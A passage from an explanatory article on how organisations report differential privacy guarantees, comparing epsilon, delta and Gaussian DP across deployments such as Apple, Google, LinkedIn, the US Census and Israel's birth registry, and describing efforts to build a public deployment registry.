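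If Apple does all this, nobody can collect Mary's 60 reports and combine them, and an epsilon of 480 greatly overstates what anyone could learn. It is also an overstatement if the 60 words are unrelated, because an attacker who wants to know about one word can use only the report on that word. But the mathematical guarantee covers only the noise. Phone users still have to trust Apple to discard the IP addresses, even though the appeal of the local model was that they would not need to trust the collector. Apple has since extended the approach to the prompts people type to create their own emoji, and its description of that system gives neither an epsilon nor a daily limit.

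LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API lets marketers ask which articles are popular with groups such as software engineers. It uses the central model and protects each member rather than each event. According to Desfontaines, each answer has ε = 0.15, and a monthly cap limits each analyst's total to 34.9. At 0.15, an attacker's 10% suspicion can rise to only 11.4%, while at 34.9 the guarantee allows it to rise to near certainty.

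*LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) assumes that analysts do not collude, so each has a separate budget under the cap. Two analysts who pooled their answers could reach a combined epsilon of up to 69.8. The paper also argues that renewing the budget monthly is acceptable if the underlying data change at a similar pace, and the service keeps its data for only 30 days. This works for a member whose reading in April reveals nothing about her reading in March. If she reads about the same illness every month, each new budget gives an analyst another chance to find out.

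Renewal can also be easy to miss when reports overlap. Each of LinkedIn's monthly reports on which companies are hiring covers three months of data. A member's job change appears in three successive reports, so Desfontaines triples the epsilon in LinkedIn's paper to get 14.4.

Multiplying epsilons to compare systems over the same period can mislead, as an example from Desfontaines shows. One system protects each day of a person's data at ε = 0.2, and another protects each month of her data at ε = 3. Over a month, the daily system's guarantee adds up to ε = 6, so the monthly system looks stronger. But for a single sensitive day, such as one with a visit to a clinic, the daily system guarantees ε = 0.2 and the monthly one only ε = 3. Which system is stronger depends on whether the sensitive information is in one day's data or in a month's pattern.

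### Removing a record or replacing it

The same mechanism can have up to twice the epsilon when the definition of privacy considers replacing a record instead of adding or removing one. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients with each blood group and adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to every count. Removing Mary, who is in group A, lowers one count by 1. That changes the probability of any published table by a factor of at most e, so ε = 1. Changing her record from group A to group B lowers one count and raises another. Each change can contribute a factor of e, for a total of e², so ε = 2. The noise and the protection are the same in both cases.

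If the hospital publishes only the number of patients with diabetes, replacing Mary's record changes that number by at most 1, just as removing it does, so epsilon does not double.

Two Apple documents give different flipping probabilities for the company's emoji collection at the same epsilon. The phone converts an emoji into a position in a list of 1,024 bits, marks that position, and flips each bit with a small probability before sending the list. A different emoji would usually change two bits, because the mark would move from one position to another. Apple's 2017 paper therefore gives each bit half of the epsilon, flipping it with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)), which is 11.9% at ε = 4. Apple's technical overview gives the probability as 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 1.8%. If phones used that formula, the epsilon for exchanging one emoji for another would be 8, although Apple would still call it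 4. The overview's formula may be a mistake, since the paper proves its version and the online summary repeats the paper's formula, but a reader who had only the overview could not tell.

Model trainers sometimes use another comparison, called "zeroing-out", in which one example contributes nothing but the dataset stays the same size. VaultGemma's ε of 2 uses this comparison, and its ε for replacing one sequence with another could be as high as 4. The Census Bureau used replacement for the 2020 census, which makes its values look larger than those of systems that compare datasets by only adding or removing a person. Desfontaines says his list ignores this difference, so one entry's ε can be up to twice another's even when the protection is the same.

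### Who sees the data before the noise hides them

Gboard, Google's Android keyboard, also looks for words missing from its dictionaries. For this feature, Desfontaines lists ε = 10 per word in the local model and ε = 0.32 per word, at δ = 10^(−10), in the central model. Both values describe the same system, but they limit what different attackers can learn.

For example, suppose a million people answer a yes-or-no question by randomised response at ε = 10. Mary's report is almost certainly true, but about 45 people give false answers, and that number typically varies by about 7 from one survey to the next. Someone who sees only the total number of "yes" answers cannot tell whether a difference of 1 comes from Mary or from other people's errors. As more people take part, their errors hide her answer better and the central epsilon gets smaller. Gboard's method is more elaborate, but its central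 value also depends on how many people take part and on nobody seeing the separate reports.

If an attacker did see a single report, the local value would apply. Even then he might not learn which word Mary had typed, because there are many possible words. If he thought 100,000 words equally likely, his belief in the right one could rise to 18% at ε = 10. If he only wanted to know which of two words she had typed, he could become practically certain at the same ε.

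The unit of protection matters here too. Google's epsilon covers a single word, and a user can contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. Adding up the epsilons for all 60 words gives 19.2 in the central model and 600 in the local model.

Google's 0.32 is a central value and Apple's 8 per word is a local one, so the 25-fold difference between them mostly reflects how each company chose to report. Google's local value is 10. Like Google, Apple mixes records from many people, so it could presumably report a much smaller central value, as Desfontaines points out.

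### Sums that go wrong and steps that nobody counts

OhmConnect, a company that pays households to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, shared data about its customers' energy use with help from the firm Recurve. The technical paper on the project gives ε = 0.843. The analysis used a random sample of 12.4% of customers, which improves privacy because a household outside the sample cannot affect the result. Without sampling, epsilon would have been 6.8, and the paper's figure is 6.8 multiplied by 0.124.

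That shortcut is nearly right for a small epsilon and badly wrong for a large one. With probability 0.876 a household is outside the sample, and its data make no difference. With probability 0.124 it is inside, and some results can be up to e^6.8, or about 898, times as likely as they would be without it. The average of the two cases is

0.876 × 1 + 0.124 × 898 ≈ 112

and the epsilon is the logarithm of that number, 4.72. Desfontaines made this correction in his list. For an attacker who thinks there is a 10% chance that a household is in the data, 0.843 would limit his suspicion to 21%, while 4.72 lets it reach 93%. Even the corrected value may be too low. The formula assumes a uniformly random sample, whereas the paper also mentions choosing households separately from different groups, and Desfontaines is unsure whether the formula still applies. If it does not, the epsilon is 6.8.

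An organisation can also calculate epsilon correctly but leave out a step of the process. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Facebook published maps of how much people were moving around, with ε = 2 for each user and day. It omitted regions with fewer than 300 users, apparently without adding noise to the user counts first. If a region had exactly 300 users, including Mary, its probability of appearing on the map would be 1 with her data and 0 without them. No finite epsilon allows that unless delta is 1. The stated epsilon does not cover this risk, though it is probably small in practice because few people are in Mary's position.

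Google safely removed small counts from its urban mobility data by adding the noise first and then dropping the noisy counts below 100, so the removal relied only on counts that the noise already protected. The data could still leak information about one person. If Mary is the only person who made a certain trip, the noise could in principle lift her count of 1 above the threshold, and the trip would appear in the data only because of her. The chance of this is about 2 × 10^(−29), which matches the delta that Bassolas and colleagues reported.

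Other releases also include steps that their epsilon does not cover. Facebook used differential privacy to decide which web addresses to include in a large dataset of shared links, but did not count that step in the epsilon it reported. LinkedIn prepares the data for its report on sought-after skills with a step that is not differentially private, which Desfontaines says makes an exact guarantee technically impossible. VaultGemma's vocabulary, the list of tokens into which it splits text, comes from earlier Google models and has no privacy guarantee.

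### What to ask before comparing two values

Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need a Standard*, interviewed 12 experts about what an organisation should disclose along with its epsilon. The experts agreed that delta and the privacy unit are vital, though they agreed less about which values are normal. The cases above suggest a longer set of questions to ask about each of the two systems:

- What is one privacy unit, and how many units can one person contribute? If the answer is "a user", is that a person, a device, an account or a household?
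- When does the budget renew, and does the organisation replace the data at the same time? Do successive releases reuse the same events?
- Does each analyst get a separate budget, and what would stop two of them from pooling their answers?
- Do neighbouring datasets differ by removing a record, replacing it or zeroing it out?
- Is the value local or central? If it is central, who sees the data or the separate reports before the noise hides them?
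- At what delta does the epsilon hold? The same noise gives a different epsilon at a different delta.
- Does the total include every step that used the raw data, such as choosing categories, dropping small groups and building a vocabulary?
- Has the organisation published enough for an outsider to redo the calculation? Desfontaines could correct OhmConnect's epsilon only because the paper gave the sampling rate and the value before sampling.

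## Is one pair of epsilon and delta enough to describe a guarantee?

Gaussian noise has no finite epsilon at δ = 0. However much of it a data holder adds, some extremely unlikely outputs remain far more likely with Mary's record than without it, and no factor e^ε bounds the ratio of the two probabilities for every output. At every delta above 0, Gaussian noise has a finite epsilon, so a mechanism that uses it, such as DP-SGD or the 2020 census algorithm, satisfies infinitely many pairs (ε, δ). An organisation that publishes only one pair leaves out the information in the others.

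### One count, many pairs

Suppose the hospital adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to its count of patients with diabetes. The published count satisfies every pair in this table. The last column shows how many members each pair alone would let an attacker correctly flag if he wrongly flags 10% of non-members.

| ε | δ | Highest true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
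| 0 | 0.197 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.052 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.0068 | 28% |
| 2 | 10^(−5) | 74% |
| 2.7 | 10^(−8) | 94% |

The last column is the smaller of two limits, which are the ones for pure epsilon with δ added:

true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − δ − false positive rate)

All five pairs hold at the same time, so the attacker cannot exceed 22%. But by convention the hospital would publish ε = 2 at δ = 10^(−5), and a reader who knew only that pair would have to allow for 74%. Kulynych makes this point in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, using a Gaussian mechanism with the same pair.

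The conventional pair gives an exact bound for an attacker who wrongly flags about 1 non-member in 94,000, and the bound gets looser as his false positive rate moves away from that. The pair with ε = 0.5 gives a much tighter bound for the attacker in the table, but its delta is 0.052, which hardly anyone would publish. A procedure that publishes everyone's records one time in twenty also satisfies that pair, and a reader who has only the pair cannot tell that procedure from Gaussian noise.

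The full guarantee can be written as a privacy profile or a trade-off curve. The privacy profile gives the smallest delta at every epsilon. The trade-off curve gives the lowest rate of missed members an attacker can achieve at every false positive rate. Each pair of epsilon and delta sets a lower bound on the trade-off curve, and the curve equals the highest of these bounds at each point. Jinshuo Dong, Aaron Roth and Weijie Su proved that the profile and the curve contain the same information, so anyone who has one can calculate the other. Software called a numerical accountant can calculate both almost exactly, even for DP-SGD.

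### Gaussian differential privacy

A curve is awkward to quote and hard to rank against another. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) want a summary that is short, ranks mechanisms correctly and fits the mechanisms people use. They propose using Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, which Dong, Roth and Su had introduced.

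Imagine two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are a distance μ apart. Someone draws a single number from one of them, and the attacker guesses which. A procedure satisfies μ-GDP if telling whether Mary's record is in the data is at least as hard as making that guess. In terms of error rates,

true positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ^(−1)(false positive rate) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x, and Φ^(−1) is its inverse. The corresponding privacy profile, from which the deltas in the table come, is

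δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε × Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

For a count with Gaussian noise, μ is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise, so the hospital's count has μ = 0.5. The combined μ of several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. A hundred counts at μ = 0.1 each therefore have a combined μ of 1.

Gomez and colleagues apply this to a model that Soham De and colleagues trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images. The training took 2,000 updates, each on a random third of the images, and its guarantee was ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−5). Its μ is 1.57. At a false positive rate of 10%, Φ^(−1)(0.1) is −1.28, adding 1.57 gives 0.29, and Φ(0.29) is 0.61, so the best possible attack finds at most 61% of the training images. The single pair gives a limit of over 99.9%. At a false positive rate of 1%, μ gives a limit of 22%, while the pair still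 gives over 99.9%.

To find μ, they calculate the exact trade-off curve with an accountant and take the smallest μ whose Gaussian curve never lies above it. This μ can overstate the risk but cannot understate it. Some researchers think of GDP as an approximation, and an older formula for DP-SGD did understate the privacy loss of real training runs, because it held only in the limit of infinitely many updates. The new method does not use that formula.

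### When a larger epsilon is more private

Gomez and colleagues give an example of two Gaussian mechanisms, one with ε = 6 at δ = 10^(−5) and the other with ε = 8 at δ = 10^(−9). The one with ε = 8 is more private, as becomes clear when both have the same delta:

| Published as | ε at δ = 10^(−5) | ε at δ = 10^(−9) | μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 6, δ = 10^(−5) | 6 | 8.3 | 1.31 |
| ε = 8, δ = 10^(−9) | 5.7 | 8 | 1.26 |

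At a 10% false positive rate, the best attacks find 51% of members when epsilon is 6 and 49% when it is 8. Someone who compared only the epsilons would get both the order and the size of the gap wrong. Such mismatches are probably common, because people usually set delta according to the size of the dataset.

A data holder can also exploit this freedom. In draft guidelines, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023) gave the example of a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a variant that the Census Bureau uses for privacy accounting. The same guarantee converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10^(−2) and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10^(−20). NIST recommended δ = 10^(−5) for most conversions and told organisations to publish the original parameter as well so that others could redo the calculation.

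### How much a summary loses

Any summary shorter than the full trade-off curve may lose information. Gomez and colleagues measure this loss with a quantity they call regret, adapted from work by Georgios Kaissis and colleagues. If the exact curve is shifted down and to the left by equal amounts, the regret is the smallest shift that leaves no part of it above the summary's curve.

Regret is also the largest gap, over all of an attacker's possible prior beliefs that Mary is in the data, between the lowest error rate he can actually achieve and the lowest that the summary allows. In the CIFAR-10 example, an attacker who starts at 50/50 must be wrong at least 21.6% of the time, but the pair (8, 10^(−5)) guarantees only that he is wrong at least 0.03% of the time. That gap accounts for nearly all of the pair's regret of 21.7%. The regret of μ = 1.57 is 0.1%. The best zCDP parameter for the same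 training run has a regret of 21.8%, no better than the pair's.

Pure epsilon has a regret of 3.4% when it describes the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1, so μ fits this DP-SGD run much more closely than epsilon fits the textbook mechanism it was designed for.

Gomez and colleagues treat μ as a practically complete description when regret is below 1%. μ then overstates the best attack's advantage (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. As a rule of thumb, DP-SGD meets this threshold if it runs for at least 400 updates with a noise parameter of at least 2. Their calculations assume that each example enters each batch independently at random, and that neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one example.

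### The census algorithm

The fit is also close outside machine learning. Gomez and colleagues get μ = 2.702 for the algorithm behind the 2020 census, under the budget that the Census Bureau published in August 2022. Their calculation takes a few seconds on a laptop, while an earlier analysis by Buxin Su and colleagues took more than nine hours on 96 virtual processors.

A precisely described guarantee can still be weak. At μ = 2.702, an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of the people whose data was not used could correctly flag up to 65% of those whose data was. If a person were equally likely to be in either group, the attacker could guess correctly up to 91% of the time.

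The census's redistricting data, a smaller release with a smaller budget, show that apparent risk can depend heavily on how someone states the guarantee. All four rows below describe the same noise and an attacker with a 1% false positive rate. Terada, Ito and colleagues compiled the figures in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (2026). The first two come from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, and the last two match the success rates Kifer and colleagues found.

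| What the reader knows | Highest true positive rate |
|---|---|
| The published pair, ε = 19.61 at δ = 10^(−10) | 99.9999997% |
| The most favourable single pair, at any δ | 99.7% |
| The zCDP parameter, ρ = 2.63 | 70% |
| That the noise is Gaussian, so μ = 2.29 | 49% |

The last row is calculated as if the Bureau's noise were ordinary Gaussian noise, although it takes only whole-number values. Nobody has proved that this gives a strict limit here, though simulations of the actual noise support it.

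Even the 19.61 depends partly on how the budget was reported. Terada and colleagues traced it to the sum of two converted values, 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing. Adding the two budgets in zCDP and converting only once gives 17.44, a figure already in the Bureau's budget document.

### Where μ fits badly

Randomised response is one of the mechanisms that μ describes poorly. Any mechanism with pure epsilon satisfies GDP with

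μ = −2 × Φ^(−1)(1/(e^ε + 1))

For the coin survey, where ε = ln 3, this gives μ = 1.35. That value implies that an attacker who flags only 1% of the people who did not do the thing could find up to 16% of those who did, but he can actually find only 3%. In the case that Gomez and colleagues plot, the regret is 5.8%. For mechanisms like the coin survey, epsilon alone describes the guarantee better than μ does.

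Some mechanisms have no finite μ. GDP rules out any output that would be impossible without Mary's record, while a positive delta may permit one. The extreme case is the procedure that publishes one random person's complete record. The same problem arises in a more ordinary case, when the data determine which categories appear in a table. Google's mobility data had no finite μ for this reason, even though its delta was too small to be a practical concern.

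For other algorithms, nobody has worked out the curve. One is the general form of report-noisy-max, which adds noise to the scores of several options and picks the one with the highest noisy score. PATE, which trains a model on the votes of other models, depends on this algorithm. Researchers also have only pure or approximate guarantees for smooth sensitivity, which adjusts the noise to the dataset. In these cases, Gomez and colleagues advise publishing the tightest guarantee available, together with epsilon at a fixed delta.

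Past releases are hard to convert to μ, because a published pair with δ above 0 does not imply any value of μ. *Converters between differential privacy variants*, a page on Damien Desfontaines's website, has an arrow from Gaussian to approximate differential privacy but none going back. An outsider can calculate μ only if the organisation has disclosed the mechanism and its noise.

And μ is no easier than epsilon for a patient deciding whether to take part in a study. "Two bell curves half a standard deviation apart" is exact, but it helps only people who already know what a standard deviation is. Its advantage is that anyone with a calculator can turn it into attack rates:

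| μ | ε at δ = 10^(−5), for Gaussian noise | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate | At a 10% false positive rate | Highest accuracy on a 50/50 guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 1.3% | 12% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.4% | 22% | 60% |
| 1 | 4.4 | 9.2% | 39% | 69% |
| 2 | 10 | 37% | 76% | 84% |

### Adoption and dispute

Researchers have begun to use μ. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google Research, in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026), follow Gomez and colleagues in preferring it and note that it is increasingly popular in privacy audits. They plant test examples in the training data, attack the finished model and convert the attack's error rates into an estimate of μ, which tends to stay fairly stable across attack thresholds. The algorithms in *Fully Node-Private Gradient Descent* (2026) have μ-GDP guarantees, and *Near-Optimal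 Private Tests for Simple and MLR Hypotheses* (2026), a statistics paper, describes GDP as on its way to becoming the accepted state of the art.

Published guarantees have changed less. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela observed in June 2026 that people still almost always state the final guarantee as a pair. One reason is regulation. *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers* (2026) uses μ for its calculations, then explains how to convert back to epsilon and delta for regulatory reporting. The final version of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) came out before most of this work. In it, Near, Darais and colleagues warn that a single pair can be much too loose and that full curves are hard to interpret.

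An organisation that wanted to switch would also need to choose μ, but the existing advice is about epsilon. Kulynych and Honkela looked for the μ that allows attackers the same success as a given pure epsilon. The answer depends on the attacker's false positive rate, and for ε = 1 it is 0.40 at a rate of 1% and 0.23 at 0.001%. They recommend μ = ε/5 as a cautious general rule, and ε/3 where unlikely events do not matter. Their tables stop at ε = 2. If the rules held at higher values, the CIFAR-10 model with μ = 1.57 would correspond to a pure epsilon of about 8 under the cautious rule, the same number as in its original pair, and 4.7 under the looser one.

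The main challenge came in November 2026 from Terada and colleagues, who accept the case against the single pair but object to replacing it with μ, because μ is not on epsilon's scale and can rank mechanisms wrongly. Their example compares Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance on a single count. At δ = 10^(−10), the Laplace count has ε = 1 and the Gaussian count has ε = 4.49, so the Laplace count looks more private. Their μ values are 1.03 and 0.71, which make the Gaussian count look more private. In fact, neither is more private at every false positive rate. At a rate of 1%, the best attack finds 2.7% of members under Laplace noise and 5.3% under Gaussian noise, while at 25% it finds 63% and 51%.

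This counts against Gomez and colleagues' claim that μ values are comparable across all mechanisms, whatever the regret. A smaller μ means a stronger guarantee, but the mechanism with the smaller μ is reliably more private only if μ fits both mechanisms well. Here μ does not fit the Laplace mechanism well, because the regret is 3.7%, much higher than their threshold.

Terada and colleagues propose reporting an "operationally equivalent ε" instead, which is the smallest pure epsilon that allows the same true positive rate at a stated false positive rate. For the redistricting data, the true positive rate is at most 70% at a 1% false positive rate. The ratio of the two is 70, and its natural logarithm gives an equivalent epsilon of 4.25. At false positive rates of 5% and 10%, the values are 2.94 and 3.18. These values look much less alarming than 19.61, but they follow from the same published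 budget.

Equivalent epsilons are also easy to misread. The redistricting data do not satisfy pure differential privacy at ε = 4.25 or any other value, and the equivalent epsilon grows without limit as the false positive rate falls. With μ = 2.29, it is already about 7.8 for an attacker who wrongly flags 1 person in 100,000, a rate that matters when searching a whole country for a few targets. Terada and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the original ρ and a range of equivalent epsilons over a stated interval of false positive rates. Here the range is 2.93 to 4.25 for rates between 1% and 10%. Whoever writes the report still chooses the interval, much as they now choose delta.

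## Which values do organisations use, and do they publish them?

Organisations that use differential privacy describe it in research papers, technical notes and blog posts, but some never state their epsilon. Desfontaines collects what they publish and recalculates epsilon where he finds a mistake, as he did for OhmConnect. The table gives some entries from his list, grouped by unit because values with different units should not be ranked together.

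| Unit | Period | Release | ε | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | All data in the release | Microsoft, US broadband coverage | 0.2 | 0 |
| One person | All data in the release | US Census Bureau, earnings of college graduates | 3 | 0 |
| One person | All data in the release | LinkedIn, estimates of members' race and ethnicity | 4.5 | 0 |
| One person | All data in the release | US Census Bureau, OnTheMap (where people live and work) | 8.6 | 10^(−5) |
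| One person | All data in the release | Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, trafficking victims | 12 | 5.8 × 10^(−6) |
| One birth | Births in 2014 | Israel's Ministry of Health, live births | 9.98 | 0 |
| One person's data | Six hours | Microsoft, use of apps in Windows | 1.67 | none listed |
| One person's data | A day | Wikimedia Foundation, page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | 10^(−5) |
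| One person's data | A day | Google, Community Mobility Reports | 2.64 | none listed |
| One person's data | A week | Google, travel data for cities (Environmental Insights Explorer) | 2 | 0 |
| One editor's work on one project in one country | A month | Wikimedia Foundation, editor statistics | 2 | 0 |
| The same | A month | Wikimedia Foundation, one-off release on Russian editors | 0.1 | 0 |
| One small business | All data in the release | US Census Bureau, County Business Patterns (trial tables) | 34.92 | 10^(−5) |

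All the values are for the central model except the Windows one, which is for the local model. The value in the last row depends on the size of the business, and 34.92 is for one with four employees and a yearly payroll of $100,000. Three of the rows are Census Bureau products. These may have no successors because, as Desfontaines wrote in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Department of Commerce banned added noise from everything the Bureau publishes in June 2026.

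The values run from 0.1 to 34.92, but these two aren't directly comparable because the smallest protects a month of someone's editing and the largest protects a business. Among the releases that protect a whole person, the values still run from 0.2 to 12, a 60-fold range. If an attacker has a 10% suspicion about someone, a release can raise it to up to 12% at ε = 0.2 and to near certainty at ε = 12.

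The trafficking data have a larger epsilon than Microsoft's broadband data, although they are more sensitive. A trafficking victim could be in danger if someone recognised her, while few people mind others knowing that they have fast internet. The difference probably has more to do with what each organisation wanted to publish. Microsoft's broadband data give a percentage for each postal code. The trafficking and Israeli datasets are synthetic microdata, tables of invented records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. Such a table has to get many statistics right at once, which requires a larger epsilon.

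In four of the rows, the budget renews every week or more often. Google's mobility reports, published during the COVID-19 pandemic, counted each person in at most six statistics a day at ε = 0.44 each, which gives 2.64. Over 30 days, simple addition gives 79. For Wikimedia's page views it gives 21.6, but the foundation does its accounting in zCDP, which allows a much better total. Its daily ρ is 0.015, so 30 days come to 0.45, and the usual conversion is

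ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

At δ = 10^(−5), this gives about 5 for a month and 21 for a year.

The same epsilon can give different protection when the unit of privacy changes. The Wikimedia Foundation released page views from July 2015 to February 2017, and from then until February 2023, at ε = 1. The unit was 300 page views a day in the first period and 30 in the second. Someone who opened 300 pages in a day therefore has a guarantee of ε = 1 for the first period and a weaker one of ε = 10 for the second.

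### What organisations leave out

Desfontaines's main list includes only projects whose makers have published both the epsilon and the privacy unit. About fifteen other projects mention differential privacy but leave out essential information.

Some organisations don't publish an exact epsilon. Google uses differential privacy in Google Maps to show how busy a place is and which dishes a restaurant's customers like, but publishes neither epsilon nor the method. For a feature that improves text selection on Android phones, Google has said only that epsilon is "in the hundreds".

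Other organisations publish an epsilon without stating the unit it protects. Spectus, a location-data company, published figures on people's movements during a hurricane with a total ε of 10, but did not say whether that covers a person, a day or a trip. Microsoft gives ε = 4 for its suggested replies to office messages. A separate Microsoft post suggests that 4 is the company's standard for machine learning and covers each user's data over six months, but a reader has to find that post and assume it applies to the suggested replies.

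The Opportunity Atlas, a Census Bureau dataset on economic mobility, has a reported epsilon of 8 but no reported delta. Its documentation mentions normally distributed noise, which requires a delta, so the Bureau must have used one.

The table therefore describes the more open organisations, and nobody knows whether the others use larger values. Desfontaines warns against judging organisations by his list, because the risk to people also depends on how sensitive the data are, how long the organisation keeps them and who can see them.

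### How Israel arrived at 9.98

Most published values come without an explanation, but Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, the two computer scientists who designed the release of Israel's birth data with the Ministry of Health, explained how they chose theirs. Their 2024 paper, *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, describes a dataset of 165,915 births in 2014, with the month of birth, the mother's age, how many children she has had, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and weight.

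Hod and Canetti first proposed publishing a fixed set of noisy tables, the approach with the best-developed methods. The ministry's team refused because it wanted a file with one row per birth. That led to synthetic data, which the team also rejected at first, partly because people might think the government was publishing fake records to hide something. The team accepted the idea when Hod and Canetti added a test that nearly every synthetic row must closely match a different real row.

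That test became one of eight that a dataset had to pass before release. The most important test required that no count in any table someone could make from the file be wrong by more than 1% of the total number of births. The procedure trains a model on the real records, uses the model to generate a synthetic dataset, runs the tests with added noise and starts again if the dataset fails any of them. Each attempt uses ε = 4 for the model and ε = 0.99 for the tests.

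Liu and Talwar had proved in 2019 that a procedure that publishes only the first success has twice the ε of one attempt, however many attempts it needs. Here that gives ε = 9.98, whereas adding up the ε of ten attempts would give 49.9. The probability of publishing a particular dataset is the probability that one attempt produces it and it passes, divided by the probability that an attempt passes. One person's record can change each of these two probabilities by a factor of at most e^4.99, so it can change their ratio by a factor of at most e^9.98.

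They chose the 4 and the 0.99 by experiment. To avoid using up budget on the real data, they practised on public records of American births, sampled to match the number in Israel. They had hoped for ε ≤ 1, the range in which they thought the theory gives a meaningful promise, but the results were not accurate enough. Finding no guidelines for larger values, they made three rules:

- Use the smallest epsilon for the tests at which the noise is small compared with the pass mark.
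- Use the smallest epsilon for the model that gives a dataset at least a 10% chance of passing.
- Keep the total to no more than 10, which they considered the middle of the range in earlier deployments.

The first two rules start with the accuracy required and find the smallest epsilon that achieves it. One of the tests, on rare values such as very low birth weights, needed so much noise that Hod and Canetti suggested dropping it. The ministry's team said users needed it, so it stayed, with ε = 0.3.

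Only the third rule sets a limit, and that limit comes from precedent. The final total of 9.98 is just 0.02 below it, which suggests that the limit mattered. The limit is also a generous reading of precedent. Most values on Desfontaines's list are below 10, so 9.98 is near the middle only if a few very large values stretch the range. Hod and Canetti acknowledge that e^10 is a very weak guarantee in theory. They rely on experiments in which realistic attackers did much worse than the theory allows, and they kept the trained model private to give attackers less to work with.

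The 9.98 covers one birth, so a mother who gave birth twice in 2014 has a weaker guarantee, 19.96. The release leaves out twins, which avoids a similar problem for them. The 9.98 also doesn't account for some uses of the data. One of the authors and a member of the ministry's team looked at the raw records before finishing the rules for discarding implausible ones. According to *ATTAXONOMY* (2024), a study of attacks on differentially private releases, Israeli agencies also publish yearly birth statistics without differential privacy, including totals for every field in the dataset. An attacker can combine those statistics with the release.

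### Seven organisations in 2016

The Israeli team's mix of experiment and precedent was already common in 2016, when few organisations used differential privacy, according to interviews described in *Differential Privacy in Practice* (Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan, 2019). Between July and October that year, the researchers interviewed 11 people from seven organisations by telephone, for about two hours at a time. Three of the organisations were technology companies, and the others worked in government, telecommunications, energy and academic research. As far as the researchers knew, no other organisations were using differential privacy then.

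One organisation was considering a privacy budget of 1, 2 or 4 for a year. Another had a total budget of 0.1, which the interviewee described as "an arbitrary choice".

Other organisations had a method for choosing epsilon. Some ran simulations and raised epsilon until the results were good enough for the product. Some started from an earlier system and worked out which epsilon would give the same accuracy. One estimated how often the facts about a person change and how much an attacker could learn from repeated reports, and set epsilon from those estimates. The results were more accurate than it needed, so it could use less data. Dwork and colleagues found that this was the only approach that put privacy ahead of usefulness.

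The interviewees also disagreed about which unit to protect. One, who worked on web browsing, protected each domain name because that was the sensitive item. Another insisted on protecting the whole user, because people want protection for themselves and not for single records. Several had trouble persuading colleagues that a privacy budget could run out and that they then had to stop querying the data.

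The sample covers only seven organisations and dates from 2016. However, Dwork and colleagues wrote in 2019 that people working on newer systems were struggling with the same choices, and in 2024 Hod and Canetti still found no guidelines above ε = 1.

### The Epsilon Registry

Dwork and colleagues concluded that organisations could not learn from one another, and outsiders could not tell a real guarantee from "privacy theatre", unless the details were public. They proposed an Epsilon Registry. For each dataset, an organisation would state:

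- how information about one person could reach someone else
- the unit, and the epsilon for each unit
- the "burn rate", meaning how fast each user's privacy loss grows over time
- the total loss at which the organisation will stop using the data
- which variant of differential privacy it uses
- why it made these choices

Desfontaines's list gives the privacy unit, the epsilon and the variant of differential privacy. It doesn't include when an organisation will retire the data, and it rarely includes the organisation's reasons for its choices.

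They also wanted researchers to publish the epsilon of unpublished analyses. Suppose a researcher publishes one statistic if the Speaker of the House is in the data and a different one if he is not. Even if both statistics are differentially private, the choice between them reveals whether he is in the data.

Dwork and colleagues did not expect companies to publish epsilon voluntarily, because companies may believe that secrecy hinders attackers and may be legally liable if their practice differs from a precise public statement. The researchers therefore argued for a disclosure law, reasoning that a company must know its epsilon anyway and that publishing it does not weaken anyone's privacy. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024), a paper on gaps in research about using differential privacy, supports the registry and adds that it should include what organisations know about accuracy.

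The registry now exists, but it is voluntary. Oblivious, an Irish data-privacy company, made a first version in 2024 as a series of blog posts. It then worked on an interactive version with OpenDP, a Harvard project that develops free software for differential privacy. Priyanka Nanayakkara, Elena Ghazi and Salil Vadhan tested a prototype on practitioners for the accompanying study, *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025). According to OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry*, the prototype contained 21 deployments, and much of it went into the live registry announced in September 2025. Harvard SEAS's *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* describes the entries as self-reported and lists Apple, Microsoft and the National Statistics Office of Korea among the organisations included.

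NIST may take over the deployment registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025) proposed that NIST host the database and a public working group maintain it. The group that wrote the proposal comes from universities, Oblivious, Mozilla and NIST itself, and includes Desfontaines. In a February 2026 talk, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments*, lead author Howarth said the launch was planned for around August. NIST's page for the proposal still lists only the September 2025 draft, and the working registry is OpenDP's.

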